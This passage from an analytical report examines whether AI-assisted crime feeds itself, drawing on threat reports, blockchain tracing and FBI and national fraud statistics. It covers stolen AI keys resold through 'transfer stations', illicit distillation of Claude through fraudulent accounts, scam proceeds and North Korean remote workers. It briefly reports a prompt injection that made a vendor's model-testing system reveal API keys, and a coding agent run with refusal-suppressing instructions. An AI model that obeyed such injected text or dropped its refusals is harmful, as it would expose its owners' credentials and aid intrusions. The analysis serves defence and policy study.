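Many stolen keys end up in services that pass customers' requests on to AI developers and charge a fraction of the official price. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls these services transfer stations. Many of them advertise on Chinese online marketplaces, where one seller offered Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for ¥32.9, or about $5. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a site that sold hijacked access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the official price.

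The owners can lose a lot of money quickly. In cases Unit 42 has handled, attackers found exposed credentials and connected them to a transfer station within minutes, running up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. The identity-security company Okta lists losses of nearly $1 million at one organisation (possibly the same case), $600,000 at an AI testing organisation and $25,000 for a software architect. IBM's *LLMjacking* mentions a start-up whose bill rose from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days.

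Bills this large probably come from resale, since one transfer station can make tens of millions of requests a day. They are weak evidence of how many attacks the stolen access supported. Unit 42 notes that many of the customers are developers who want cheap access, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) traces the demand partly to researchers and students who can't afford official prices or live in countries that AI companies don't serve.

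An attacker who uses a stolen key only for his own break-ins may run up a much smaller bill and go unnoticed for longer. A working spending limit would have saved the start-up most of its $82,000, though IBM reports that some thieves get past usage caps. Even a working limit wouldn't stop an attacker who stays within the owner's normal usage.

### From one victim's key to the next victim

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) stole AI keys during several intrusions and used one key for about three weeks. In that time, they broke into a French retail chain, probed a digital-identity platform and continued their attack on a nonprofit they had already breached. One affiliate also kept working on his shop for stolen payment cards.

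This is one complete round, in which one break-in supplied the key for another. Anthropic doesn't report a second round, which would require the attackers to find and use another AI key from the retail chain or the identity platform.

It is also unclear how much difference the key made. Anthropic says the affiliates moved their existing attack work onto their victims' keys, so they must already have had another way to use AI. The stolen key saved them money and made them harder to trace, but they might have broken into the retail chain without it.

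The same doubt applies to GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of one victim's data. He then fed malicious instructions to an AI vendor's automated model-testing system, which made it reveal the vendor's keys for several AI providers. As soon as he had the stolen keys, he used them instead of his own to attack this vendor and other targets.

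He went on to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, using slight variations on a method that had worked once. Anthropic doesn't report how many of them lost keys. If several did, this would be the fastest loop in any published case. But the speed came from automation and a reusable method, and he could have paid for the AI himself.

His stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. He tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Success would have made the loop much more important, because he couldn't have bought access to the unreleased model, whereas he could replace a cancelled key to a public model by opening an account.

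The loop gain depends on what attackers would have done without the stolen key. In an invented example, attackers use one stolen AI key while breaking into five companies, and find one new AI key among the five. If they would have broken into four of the five anyway using an account they had paid for, the stolen key led to only one extra break-in. On average, that yields a fifth of a new key, so the loop gain is 0.2 and the loop soon dies out. Counting all five break-ins would instead suggest a loop gain of 1 and growth without limit.

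### Leaked keys and a fake reseller

The French-speaking activist who built a search service from breached political data (GTG-50029) seems to have depended more heavily on stolen access. His campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. He wrote a program that searched public software packages for keys their owners had left inside by mistake, then spread his requests across the working keys to blend in with the owners' traffic. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, including those he broke into.

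However, his keys came from files that anyone could download, and Anthropic doesn't describe him finding new ones inside the organisations he attacked, so the case is a one-way chain from stolen access to attacks. Better security at political parties and newspapers would have protected their data without reducing his supply of AI access. Programmers could have reduced that supply by removing keys from the software they published. He may also have chosen stolen keys to hide his identity, in which case he could have run the same campaign from his own account, at greater risk of being caught.

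GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also installed a program that stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which it then sold to other resellers. Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which the malicious program stayed on the victim's computer. When a victim reset a compromised account, the thieves received the new login too, so cancelling a stolen login does little until the victim also removes the program.

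These logins could support a loop if the resellers who bought them attracted new customers and then stole from them, but Anthropic traces the logins only as far as their sale. The part of the business that looks legitimate creates another risk, because a reseller can read everything that passes through it. Unit 42 warns that resellers may search customers' conversations for sensitive data and later use it against them.

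### What other investigators have found

Anthropic is the only source for the cases in which attackers used one victim's key against another, though other investigators have confirmed parts of the process. Unit 42's casework and the cloud-security company Sysdig's research on the site that Hackread describes both show stolen keys going into resale. According to Sysdig, the sellers searched for unprotected AI systems, tested what each one could do and then sold access to it. Sysdig also warns that buyers of stolen credentials may have further plans for the victim, but does not report seeing this happen.

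Zenity Labs came closer to observing attacks by putting decoy AI servers on the internet and waiting for people to hijack them. Between March and May 2026, three separate operators used the decoys to power attack tools. Two ran programs that automatically test computer systems for weaknesses, and the third ran a coding agent with instructions meant to stop it refusing requests. Security professionals use such testing programs legally, but they have little reason to run them on a stranger's server. Anyone could reach the decoys, so the study shows that hijacked AI was used to power attack tools, but not that an earlier attack supplied the access.

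Unit 42 describes a faster loop that hardly depends on AI. In the Shai-Hulud and Miasma campaigns, programmers who installed an infected software package unknowingly spread the infection through the software they published, and it stole credentials from each computer it reached. The stolen AI keys were a by-product, and the infection would have spread just as well without them. Unit 42 suggests that the stolen credentials could supply transfer stations for years, which seems likely only if many owners never cancel them.

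### Copying a model through false accounts

Some customers of these services want to copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. This is an ordinary method when the developer has permission, but Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says that Chinese companies reach the model through intermediaries that open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or use stolen keys. Identity fraud and card theft are therefore also ways to get AI access. In a February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

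Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's first accusations, which concerned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and involved more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies of further campaigns and published counts for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
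| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different lengths of time. DeepSeek's works out at about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average.

Alibaba's operators made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and Alibaba trained several versions of its Qwen models on the results. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and kept copies for training. In ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The requests the two companies forwarded included working logins for a Russian government database and for several large Chinese companies. Anyone who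 stole or bought such transcripts could use the logins for further break-ins, although Anthropic reports no case of this.

The main misuse concern is that the copy has the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards do not carry over, and that in its own research a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about them. If the new model's developer also publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), criminals can run it on their own computers and nobody can cancel their access.

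A copied model may lose Claude's safeguards, but its developer can add others. There is evidence for the chain from a stolen card to a copied model, but the further step to fraud or hacking is unconfirmed, and Anthropic doesn't describe any crime committed with a distilled model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a similar warning from the White House adviser Michael Kratsios, but he mentioned only safeguards that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", and losing those would make little difference to a scammer.

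Zhipu's campaign is the most relevant to cybercrime because it aimed to copy hacking skills. Anthropic says that Zhipu's researchers first tried to copy them from Claude Fable, but its safeguards spoiled the results, so they switched to another American company's best model. According to Anthropic, they used an older Claude model mainly to grade the answers.

Anthropic doesn't separate accounts opened with stolen cards from those opened with false names and valid payment, so it is hard to say how much of this copying depended on theft. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers, and MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company. In September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory on distillation. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, Chinese developers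 also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. Sharing subscriptions breaks the AI companies' rules but requires no stolen key or card, so ending key theft would probably slow distillation but not stop it.

### How the accused responded

In an earlier letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between late April and early June. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the letter. ABC News reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also did not immediately respond to questions about the US advisory.

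China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called them groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. Distillation is widely used, but that doesn't address the false accounts. The commerce ministry's earlier statement about Moonshot, translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, also combined a flat denial with a defence of the practice.

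Some independent researchers were sceptical too. In July 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who saw no evidence that Moonshot had distilled its new Kimi K3 model from American ones and pointed to its technical innovations. Anthropic published its detailed account two months later. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

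Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Moonshot, and outsiders can't inspect their account records. The advisory names six Chinese companies, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. It provides some further support, but the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the American developers. The evidence for large-scale use of Claude through false accounts seems strong. How much that use contributed to the Chinese models' abilities is much less certain, since a company can copy millions of answers and still make most of its progress through its own research.

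### What attackers could have used instead

If criminals could easily have obtained similar AI without stealing it, cancelling stolen keys would prevent few attacks. They have several options.

Some people get AI access by using free services in ways their providers don't allow. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that let other software use free AI websites and apps as if it had a paid API key. The projects drew on 64 services, and about half of the projects used the free websites of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT. An earlier security report cited in the paper describes a project that made the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot do programming work.

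Hou and colleagues found that 93% of the projects dated from 2026. This probably overstates the growth somewhat, because people may have deleted older projects that stopped working. Of the 62 services whose terms were available, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved, but many of the projects need only an ordinary free account. Free accounts have usage limits, but about a fifth of the 1,588 routes to a model could choose or switch between several accounts, so a user with enough accounts can keep using the model. Hou and colleagues counted projects, not users, so they can't say how many users are criminals.

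Criminals can also buy AI access obtained through free trials rather than stolen keys. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who abuse promotional offers and resell the access as cheap monthly plans.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, remove the need for an account. They also hide an attacker better than a stolen key does, because no developer sees the requests he runs on his own computer. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* finds that chatbots sold on criminal forums, some of them modified open-weight models, are good enough for phishing messages and simple malware but fall well below the best commercial models. A stolen key adds little for phishing, because Czybik and colleagues needed only small models on their own hardware.

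Automated break-ins are different because the model has to work through many steps without getting stuck. The best commercial models may still do this better than anything else attackers can get. The gap is probably smaller than Intezer's comparison suggests, since the products on criminal forums are not the strongest open-weight models. But the strongest ones need expensive hardware, so attackers can have reason to steal computing power even when the model is free. At least some of the Zenity Labs decoys that attackers hijacked imitated Ollama, a program people use mainly to run open-weight models.

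Attackers can also pay for access. GTG-50020 had his own keys before he took his victim's, and a developer that bans one account can't always stop the same person from opening another. Anthropic now requires some suspicious users to verify their identity. The requirement makes stolen keys more valuable, because a thief who uses a verified customer's key may never have to verify his own identity. It also gives criminals without such a key a reason to buy a false identity.

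If distilled models with published weights eventually become good enough for automated break-ins, attackers will have less reason to steal keys to the original models. In the linear model, the link from intrusions to AI access would weaken, but the base amount of harm in every channel that uses AI could rise. Someone who counted only stolen keys would see fewer and might conclude that the danger had fallen.

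## Where the proceeds of AI-assisted crime go

Financial investigators can follow payments that AI developers usually can't see, but they rarely learn how a gang used what it bought. They can use payment records to test part of the claim that scams pay for more capability. That claim holds only if a gang needed its takings to buy the AI, data or identities, and then made more money than it would have without them.

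### Scam compounds and their suppliers

Most cryptocurrencies record every payment in a public ledger, the blockchain. Anyone can see how much one wallet paid another and when, but the ledger doesn't include the owners' names. Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments for governments and businesses, identifies owners by combining the ledger with other evidence, including information from charities that fight human trafficking.

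Jacqueline Burns Koven, head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, told a US Senate committee that one known payment to a scam can lead investigators to hundreds of other victims' payments and to the services the scammers pay for (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). In one case, Chainalysis traced a ransom paid by a trafficking victim held in KK Park, a scam compound in Myanmar, to a wallet that also contained hundreds of millions of dollars in scam proceeds.

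Gangs can buy much of what they need through "guarantee services", marketplaces that advertise criminal vendors and hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. Two of them, Huione and Xinbi, dominated the trade for several years. Their vendors offer lists of potential victims, social media accounts, passports, face-changing software, AI tools and money laundering. A gang can therefore spend its proceeds on data, identities or AI access in one place.

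Other suppliers sell directly. A criminal group known as the Smishing Triad sent millions of Americans text messages about unpaid road tolls in 2025, using software from a Chinese-language vendor called Lighthouse. The vendor accepts cryptocurrency and supplies hundreds of templates for fake websites. In 20 days, criminals used about 200,000 sites made with Lighthouse to attract more than a million potential victims. Burns Koven reports the reach of these attacks but not how much the group paid for the software, or whether it paid with money from earlier scams.

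Estimates of the totals are unsettled. Burns Koven puts cryptocurrency scams at $17 billion in 2025, but Chainalysis had identified only about $14 billion when she testified and expected to find the rest later. Such revisions can be large. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, partly because the company had identified more vendors on Huione. An advisory from the Senate Banking Committee cites two estimates of how much Chinese laundering networks handled, over $16 billion from Chainalysis and over $100 billion from its competitor TRM Labs. The two companies are probably counting different things.

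If a vendor sells both face-swapping software and stolen data, even a correctly labelled payment doesn't show which one the gang bought. The ledger also doesn't include card payments, which many scammers use to buy AI tools.

### Do AI buyers earn more because of AI?

Burns Koven compares scam operations that visibly paid Chinese AI vendors with operations that did not. The vendors, many of them on Telegram, sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models.

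| | Visible payment to an AI vendor | No visible payment |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

She thinks AI is helping scammers manage more victims at once and making the larger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the difference as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". But the comparison is between different operations, and big gangs may buy more of everything, including AI.

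An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20 large gangs earn $4 million each and 80 small ones earn $100,000 each. Eight of the large gangs and two of the small ones buy AI, but it doesn't increase their earnings. The buyers still average $3.22 million, while the gangs that didn't buy it average $620,000, a slightly wider gap than the real one.

Burns Koven's other comparisons make this explanation more plausible. Scams that use phishing kits take in 688 times as much as regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk take in 238 times as much. A set of website templates is unlikely to raise a gang's earnings from, say, $10,000 to $6.9 million, so the kit buyers were probably much larger operations to begin with.

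The detection method may also widen the gap. The more payments a gang makes, the more likely Chainalysis is to spot one to an AI vendor, so large gangs would be overrepresented among the visible buyers even if small gangs bought AI just as often. But scammers who bought AI by card count as non-buyers, which would hide part of any real benefit from AI.

Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI buyers and $133 for the rest. These figures are rough, because they come from dividing a median by an average, but they suggest that AI buyers receive more payments rather than larger ones. That could happen if AI let each worker handle more victims, or if the gangs employed more workers.

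The blockchain records the date of every payment, so Chainalysis could compare each gang's income before and after its first visible AI purchase. Gangs might buy AI when they are already growing, but this comparison would still be better evidence than comparing different gangs.

The payments show that some scammers spend money on AI, but not that those scammers needed their latest takings to do so. A gang with revenue of $3.2 million could probably afford a face-swapping program even if its income fell by half.

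Small operators are more constrained by money. Hughes and colleagues found forum users who quickly hit the usage limits of AI services and looked for cheap premium accounts. One user, who sold deepfake content through social media, wrote in early 2025 that once they had money to invest, they bought a computer and then software. The user could now answer customers in a cloned voice, which helped people trust the persona. This is a first-hand account of reinvestment, although the user didn't say how much sales rose afterwards, and people on these forums have reasons to exaggerate. Some of this spending is also lost to scams. Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have seen a marked increase in scammers who sell access to Claude they don't have.

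### The North Korean remote workers

North Korea's remote-worker scheme is much better documented, because American prosecutors and sanctions officials have published evidence on nearly every stage. North Koreans pose as Americans or other foreigners, get remote technology jobs and send most of their wages to the state.

North Korean workers seeking jobs at US companies first need identities. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold them stolen American identities, which they used to get jobs at 40 companies, according to the US Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. CyberScoop reports that he managed up to 871 identities.

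The worker also has to appear to be in the United States, so helpers there receive the employer's laptop and keep it running at a "laptop farm" while the worker controls it from abroad. Didenko sent a computer to a farm that Christina Chapman ran in Arizona. Courts sentenced him to 60 months in prison and her to 102. Two other Americans, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, ran farms in a scheme that used at least 80 stolen identities at more than 100 companies. According to the US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, it brought in more than $5 million over several years, which works out to roughly $60,000 per identity.

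The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* reports that the scheme as a whole raised nearly $800 million in 2024, but doesn't explain how officials reached the figure. The figure doesn't measure employers' losses, since many of the workers did at least some of the work they were paid for.

A job also gives the worker access to the employer's systems. The Treasury says some workers secretly installed malware to copy sensitive company data, and that the scheme's operatives extort businesses. In a related case described by HR Dive, prosecutors charged four North Koreans with stealing more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two companies and laundering it. Identity fraud can therefore bring in wages and also enable data theft and extortion, so counting only the wages would miss part of the harm.

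The Treasury's account doesn't mention AI, but Anthropic's 2025 threat report, which also described the GTG-2002 extortion case, covered North Korean workers who used Claude to pass technical interviews and do their jobs. Some of them seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without Claude. If AI can replace years of training, North Korea can send out more workers, but each one still needs an identity, a laptop in the right country and a way to get paid.

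That last step needs a lot of human help. The Treasury says that Nguyen Quang Viet, who runs a company in Vietnam, converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Another associate probably let a North Korean agent use his identity to open bank accounts. In 2025 the US Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of 29 accounts used for laundering. HR Dive reports that the accounts held only "tens of thousands of dollars", which suggests most of the money had already left them.

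Investigators have traced some of the proceeds to the North Korean state. SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026) describes research by the security firm DTEX, which found that $1.97 million in payments passed through a sanctioned North Korean defence company between December 2025 and February 2026. Leaked chat logs and transaction records from a North Korean payment server support this finding. The money helps pay for weapons, supplies to Russia's military and domestic programmes. At that rate, the payments would total about $8 million a year, or 1% of the Treasury's estimate of all proceeds for 2024, so the published evidence covers only a small part of the money.

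Most of the money therefore leaves the loop. It causes serious harm elsewhere, such as by funding missiles, but doesn't help anyone get another remote job. The part that returns is what workers or their managers pay for identities and laptop farms. Didenko agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, which suggests that the identity trade was profitable. His business created a plausible feedback loop, in which stolen identities led to wages that could pay for more stolen identities. The cases don't show how much of the wages went to sellers like him, or whether a shortage of money ever stopped a worker from buying an identity. Such a shortage was probably seldom an obstacle, since revenue was $60,000 per identity.

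American prosecutors have largely targeted the helpers. In October 2026 they charged 14 people with helping North Koreans get jobs and seized 187 devices, according to *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* (Reddy, 2026). If helpers are the scarcest resource, arresting them may do more to stop the schemes than recovering the wages.

### Why a stolen password is not yet money

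The strongest objection to feedback loops is that criminals have more stolen passwords and better tools than they can use, and are limited by the difficulty of turning a crime into money they can keep. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) makes the classic case for this view.

Their argument starts from a US rule, Regulation E, under which customers get their money back when someone steals their bank password. A transfer that a thief makes with a stolen password can be reversed, so the thief needs someone else, called a money mule, to make a second transfer that can't be reversed. *Phishing and Money Mules*, by the same two researchers, describes mules as unwitting accomplices and concludes that recruiting them, not stealing passwords, appears to be the bottleneck in online fraud.

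Suppose a thief logs in to Ann's account and sends $2,000 to Bob, who thinks he has a job processing payments. Bob keeps $200 and wires $1,800 abroad. When Ann complains, the bank takes the $2,000 back from Bob. He can't reverse his own transfer, because he authorized it himself. Ann loses nothing, and Bob loses the $1,800 that the thief now has.

If a thief has 10,000 passwords but only 20 money mules, an AI tool that doubles his supply of passwords adds nothing to his income. The linear model would wrongly predict more income, because it assumes that fraud always rises in proportion to data theft. *Everything You Know About Password-Stealing Is Wrong* goes further and calls credential theft "a terrible business opportunity".

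This argument was strong for American bank passwords, but it applies less well to many current scams. In a romance or investment scam, the victim makes the payment herself, often in cryptocurrency, which she can't simply recall. Scammers tell some older people to put cash into cryptocurrency machines, and the money then moves quickly to laundering networks in South-East Asia. These scams don't require a stolen password, and they don't need a mule to make the first payment irreversible.

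Scammers still have to launder what they receive, and the issuers of some cryptocurrencies can freeze it. But the laundering industry has grown. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis' estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks. Those networks had grown from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800 in a few years. The number of wallets is a poor measure of capacity, since one launderer can open many, but the growth suggests that there is no fixed limit on how much criminals can cash out.

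Labour may still limit scam operations. Burns Koven reports that since about 2022, income from "pig butchering", in which scammers win a victim's trust before stealing from them, has dropped noticeably during the week-long Chinese New Year holiday. She uses the drop as evidence of where the scams are based. It also suggests that the business depends on scammers or launderers who take the week off, since a fully automated operation would have less reason to slow down.

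### What criminals on open forums do with AI

If the cash-out objection is right, AI will bring little extra profit to criminals who already lacked ways to make money, leaving them little to reinvest. Hughes and colleagues found something close to this when they updated their study with forum discussions up to July 2026. By then, many users had adopted Claude for ordinary programming. Users frequently announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Some supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

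Competition is part of the problem, because scammers and their competitors both had better tools. Users said prices for software services were falling and freelance work was becoming scarce. Some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to AI companions, while others believed people had become warier after seeing so much automated content.

Hughes and colleagues found no market on these forums for AI services that automate cashing out, and almost no discussion of using AI agents for the other logistics of cybercrime. They argue that if such tools worked well, people would be selling them or writing tutorials by now. This argument is reasonable for open forums, where sellers want customers, but much weaker for professional gangs, which don't need to advertise their methods. The study did not cover invitation-only groups.

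The pattern on Dread is similar. Sundriyal and colleagues counted five mentions of AI in its laundering community. At the hacking community's rate, there would have been about 117. The first of the five came in February 2025, 27 months after the release of ChatGPT.

Launderers may have little use for AI, be slow to adopt it or avoid discussing it, and Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. They found that posts about laundering attract more replies than posts about any other stage, possibly because each case depends on the country, the source of the money and the available services. A general-purpose chatbot might be good at answering questions about specific cases, and they would expect laundering to be the first stage where criminals make substantial operational use of AI.

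### Could AI ease the bottleneck?

One way AI could make cashing out easier is by helping criminals open accounts in false names. Hughes and colleagues found some discussion of using deepfaked images and video to verify accounts, and the guarantee services sell face-changing tools alongside money laundering. The criminal Anthropic calls GTG-50020 got around the checks by capturing genuine verification sessions. But these cases concern getting an account, and a bank can still freeze it when stolen money arrives.

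The other way is to recruit more mules. A mule like Bob has to believe in a fake job, and language models are good at writing plausible advertisements and answering an applicant's questions. If recruitment is the bottleneck, this could be one of the more harmful uses of AI in fraud. That is a reasonable guess, but there is no direct evidence for it. None of the experiments on phishing or romance scams tested AI-assisted recruitment, and neither forum study reports it.

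The bottleneck also affects how well separate scoring works. Suppose a gang has 20 usable logins and 20 mules, and needs one of each for every theft. An AI tool that doubles only the logins or only the mules adds no thefts, but using one of each doubles them. Two assessors who each tested one tool would therefore find no danger. But if the gang starts with 10,000 logins, doubling the mules alone would double the thefts. An assessor could then learn most of what matters by testing only the step that limits the number of thefts.

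### How much reinvestment is documented

Investigators have good evidence that criminals pay for AI, phishing software and stolen identities, but much of what they conclude about where that money comes from and how it affects criminals' income is inference. Chainalysis can connect scam wallets to AI vendors, but its comparison doesn't show how much the scammers paid or earned as a result. Prosecutors have documented Didenko's sales to North Korean workers, but not what share of their wages the workers spent on them. The deepfake seller's account covers the purchase and a benefit, but it comes from one anonymous person. None of these cases measures the full cycle, in which criminals spend their proceeds on these products and earn more as a result.

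Criminals almost certainly pay for supplies out of earlier takings, as any business does, but it is uncertain how much extra crime each reinvested dollar makes possible. It may be very little for large gangs, if tools are cheap compared with their income and what they lack is skilled staff, helpers or safe accounts. Small operators are more likely to need the money, but many don't seem to be making much.

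## Crime statistics and the effects of disruption

If data theft, identity fraud and scams feed one another, they should tend to rise together. A large data breach should lead to more account takeovers and fraud over the following months or years. When police or companies reduce one of these crimes, the crimes it feeds should fall too. Such a fall would be the strongest evidence that the crimes feed one another, because they can also rise together when the same AI model makes all of them easier or when victims become more willing to report crime.

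### Which crimes rose in the United States

Victims of online crime in the United States can report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Reported losses came to $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The changes varied a lot between types of crime:

| Crime type | Complaints in 2024 | Complaints in 2025 | Change in complaints | Change in losses |
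|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data breach | 64,882 | 67,456 | +4% | −10% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 193,407 | 191,561 | −1% | +208% |
| Identity theft | 21,403 | 31,675 | +48% | +7% |
| Investment fraud | 47,919 | 72,984 | +52% | +32% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 17,910 | 23,159 | +29% | +38% |
| Harassment and stalking | 11,672 | 21,557 | +85% | +161% |

Complaints about identity theft and investment fraud rose by about half, while complaints about data breaches and phishing, which supply the data and passwords used in other frauds, barely changed. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that more stolen data led to more fraud. Stolen data could still have contributed to the rise if criminals made fuller use of what they already had, and the phishing experiments suggested that AI might help most with this.

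Reporting habits may explain some of the increase. Complaints about harassment and stalking rose faster than those about identity theft, although harassers rarely need stolen data or money from scams.

The longer record doesn't show growth speeding up either. Reported losses rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, mostly before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Since then they have risen by 21% to 33% a year. If AI had greatly strengthened the links between channels, growth should have sped up. The slowdown doesn't mean that AI had no effect, because the pandemic had moved much of life online in the earlier years. But a rising total alone isn't evidence of a feedback loop.

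### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI labelled 22,364 of the 2025 complaints, about 2%, as related to AI. These complaints accounted for $893 million, or 4% of losses. Most of that money, $632 million, was lost to investment scams. Investment scams of all kinds, with or without AI, took $8.648 billion.

A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to AI, so the count depends on whether victims noticed the AI and chose to mention it. They are most likely to notice AI when it works badly, as in the online job interviews the FBI describes in which the applicant's lips didn't match the voice. A company that receives a well-written request for payment can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. This may be why complaints that refer to AI account for only $30 million of the $3.0 billion that businesses lost to email fraud.

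The label can also apply to scams that didn't use AI. A fake fund that promised profits from an "AI trading bot" would get the label if the victim mentioned the bot, even if the scammers wrote every message themselves.

The FBI takes the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The gap alone can't show this, because it would be just as large if most investment scammers didn't use AI. But the former scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 all described daily use of ChatGPT, which makes the FBI's explanation more plausible.

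Investment scam victims who mentioned AI lost an average of about $145,000, compared with $117,000 for those who didn't. AI may have made those scams more effective, or people who lost more may have looked harder into how the scam worked and so been more likely to mention AI. Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not measure uplift, meaning how much AI helped the scammers.

### One crime, several categories

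The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type. If a woman types her password into a fake website and a thief then empties her account, the FBI counts the loss once, perhaps as phishing or identity theft. This prevents double counting but hides the link between the two crimes. Account takeover has no row in the FBI's table, although elsewhere in the report the FBI puts it at about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses. The listed types add up to about 768,000 complaints, so almost a quarter of all complaints don't appear under any type.

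One complaint can have both the AI and cryptocurrency labels, so $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses also counts towards the FBI's cryptocurrency total.

One FBI case shows how crime categories can hide links between scams. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri received an email that seemed to come from the title company handling the sale, and sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner was also a victim, whom an overpayment scammer had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The overpayment scam had therefore supplied the bank account for the email scam, but a table of crime types would show two separate frauds.

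After the first fraud, the FBI's recovery team had the account frozen. In April, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account from the earlier case and warned the sending bank, which recalled the payment. The team's response to the first fraud therefore also prevented most of the harm from the second.

When several organisations collect reports, the same loss can be counted more than once. In Australia, the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) combines five sources, including the banks' fraud exchange and a support service for identity theft victims. The centre subtracted A$438 million from the 2025 figures because victims had reported the same scam to more than one organisation. Without that correction, the total would have been 20% too high.

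### Countries where fraud fell or grew slowly

National fraud figures don't move in roughly the same direction, as they should if AI were the main influence on fraud, because criminals can use the same AI models against people in any country. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) covers payment fraud in Britain reported by banks and card companies. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) covers Irish payment firms. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* and *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) cover Singapore.

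| Country and period | Change in cases or reports | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2025 | slight rise | +27% |
| Britain, 2025 | +11% | +4% |
| Australia, 2025 | −3% | +8% |
| Singapore, 2025 | −28% | −18% |
| Singapore, first half of 2026 | −14% | −18% |

Each change is from the same period a year earlier. The countries count different things, so the sizes of the changes aren't strictly comparable. UK Finance, for example, counts defrauded cards and accounts, so one person with two stolen cards counts as two cases. But different definitions can't easily explain Singapore's fall and the large rises in Ireland and the United States. Something other than access to AI, such as the quality of a country's defences, must matter a great deal.

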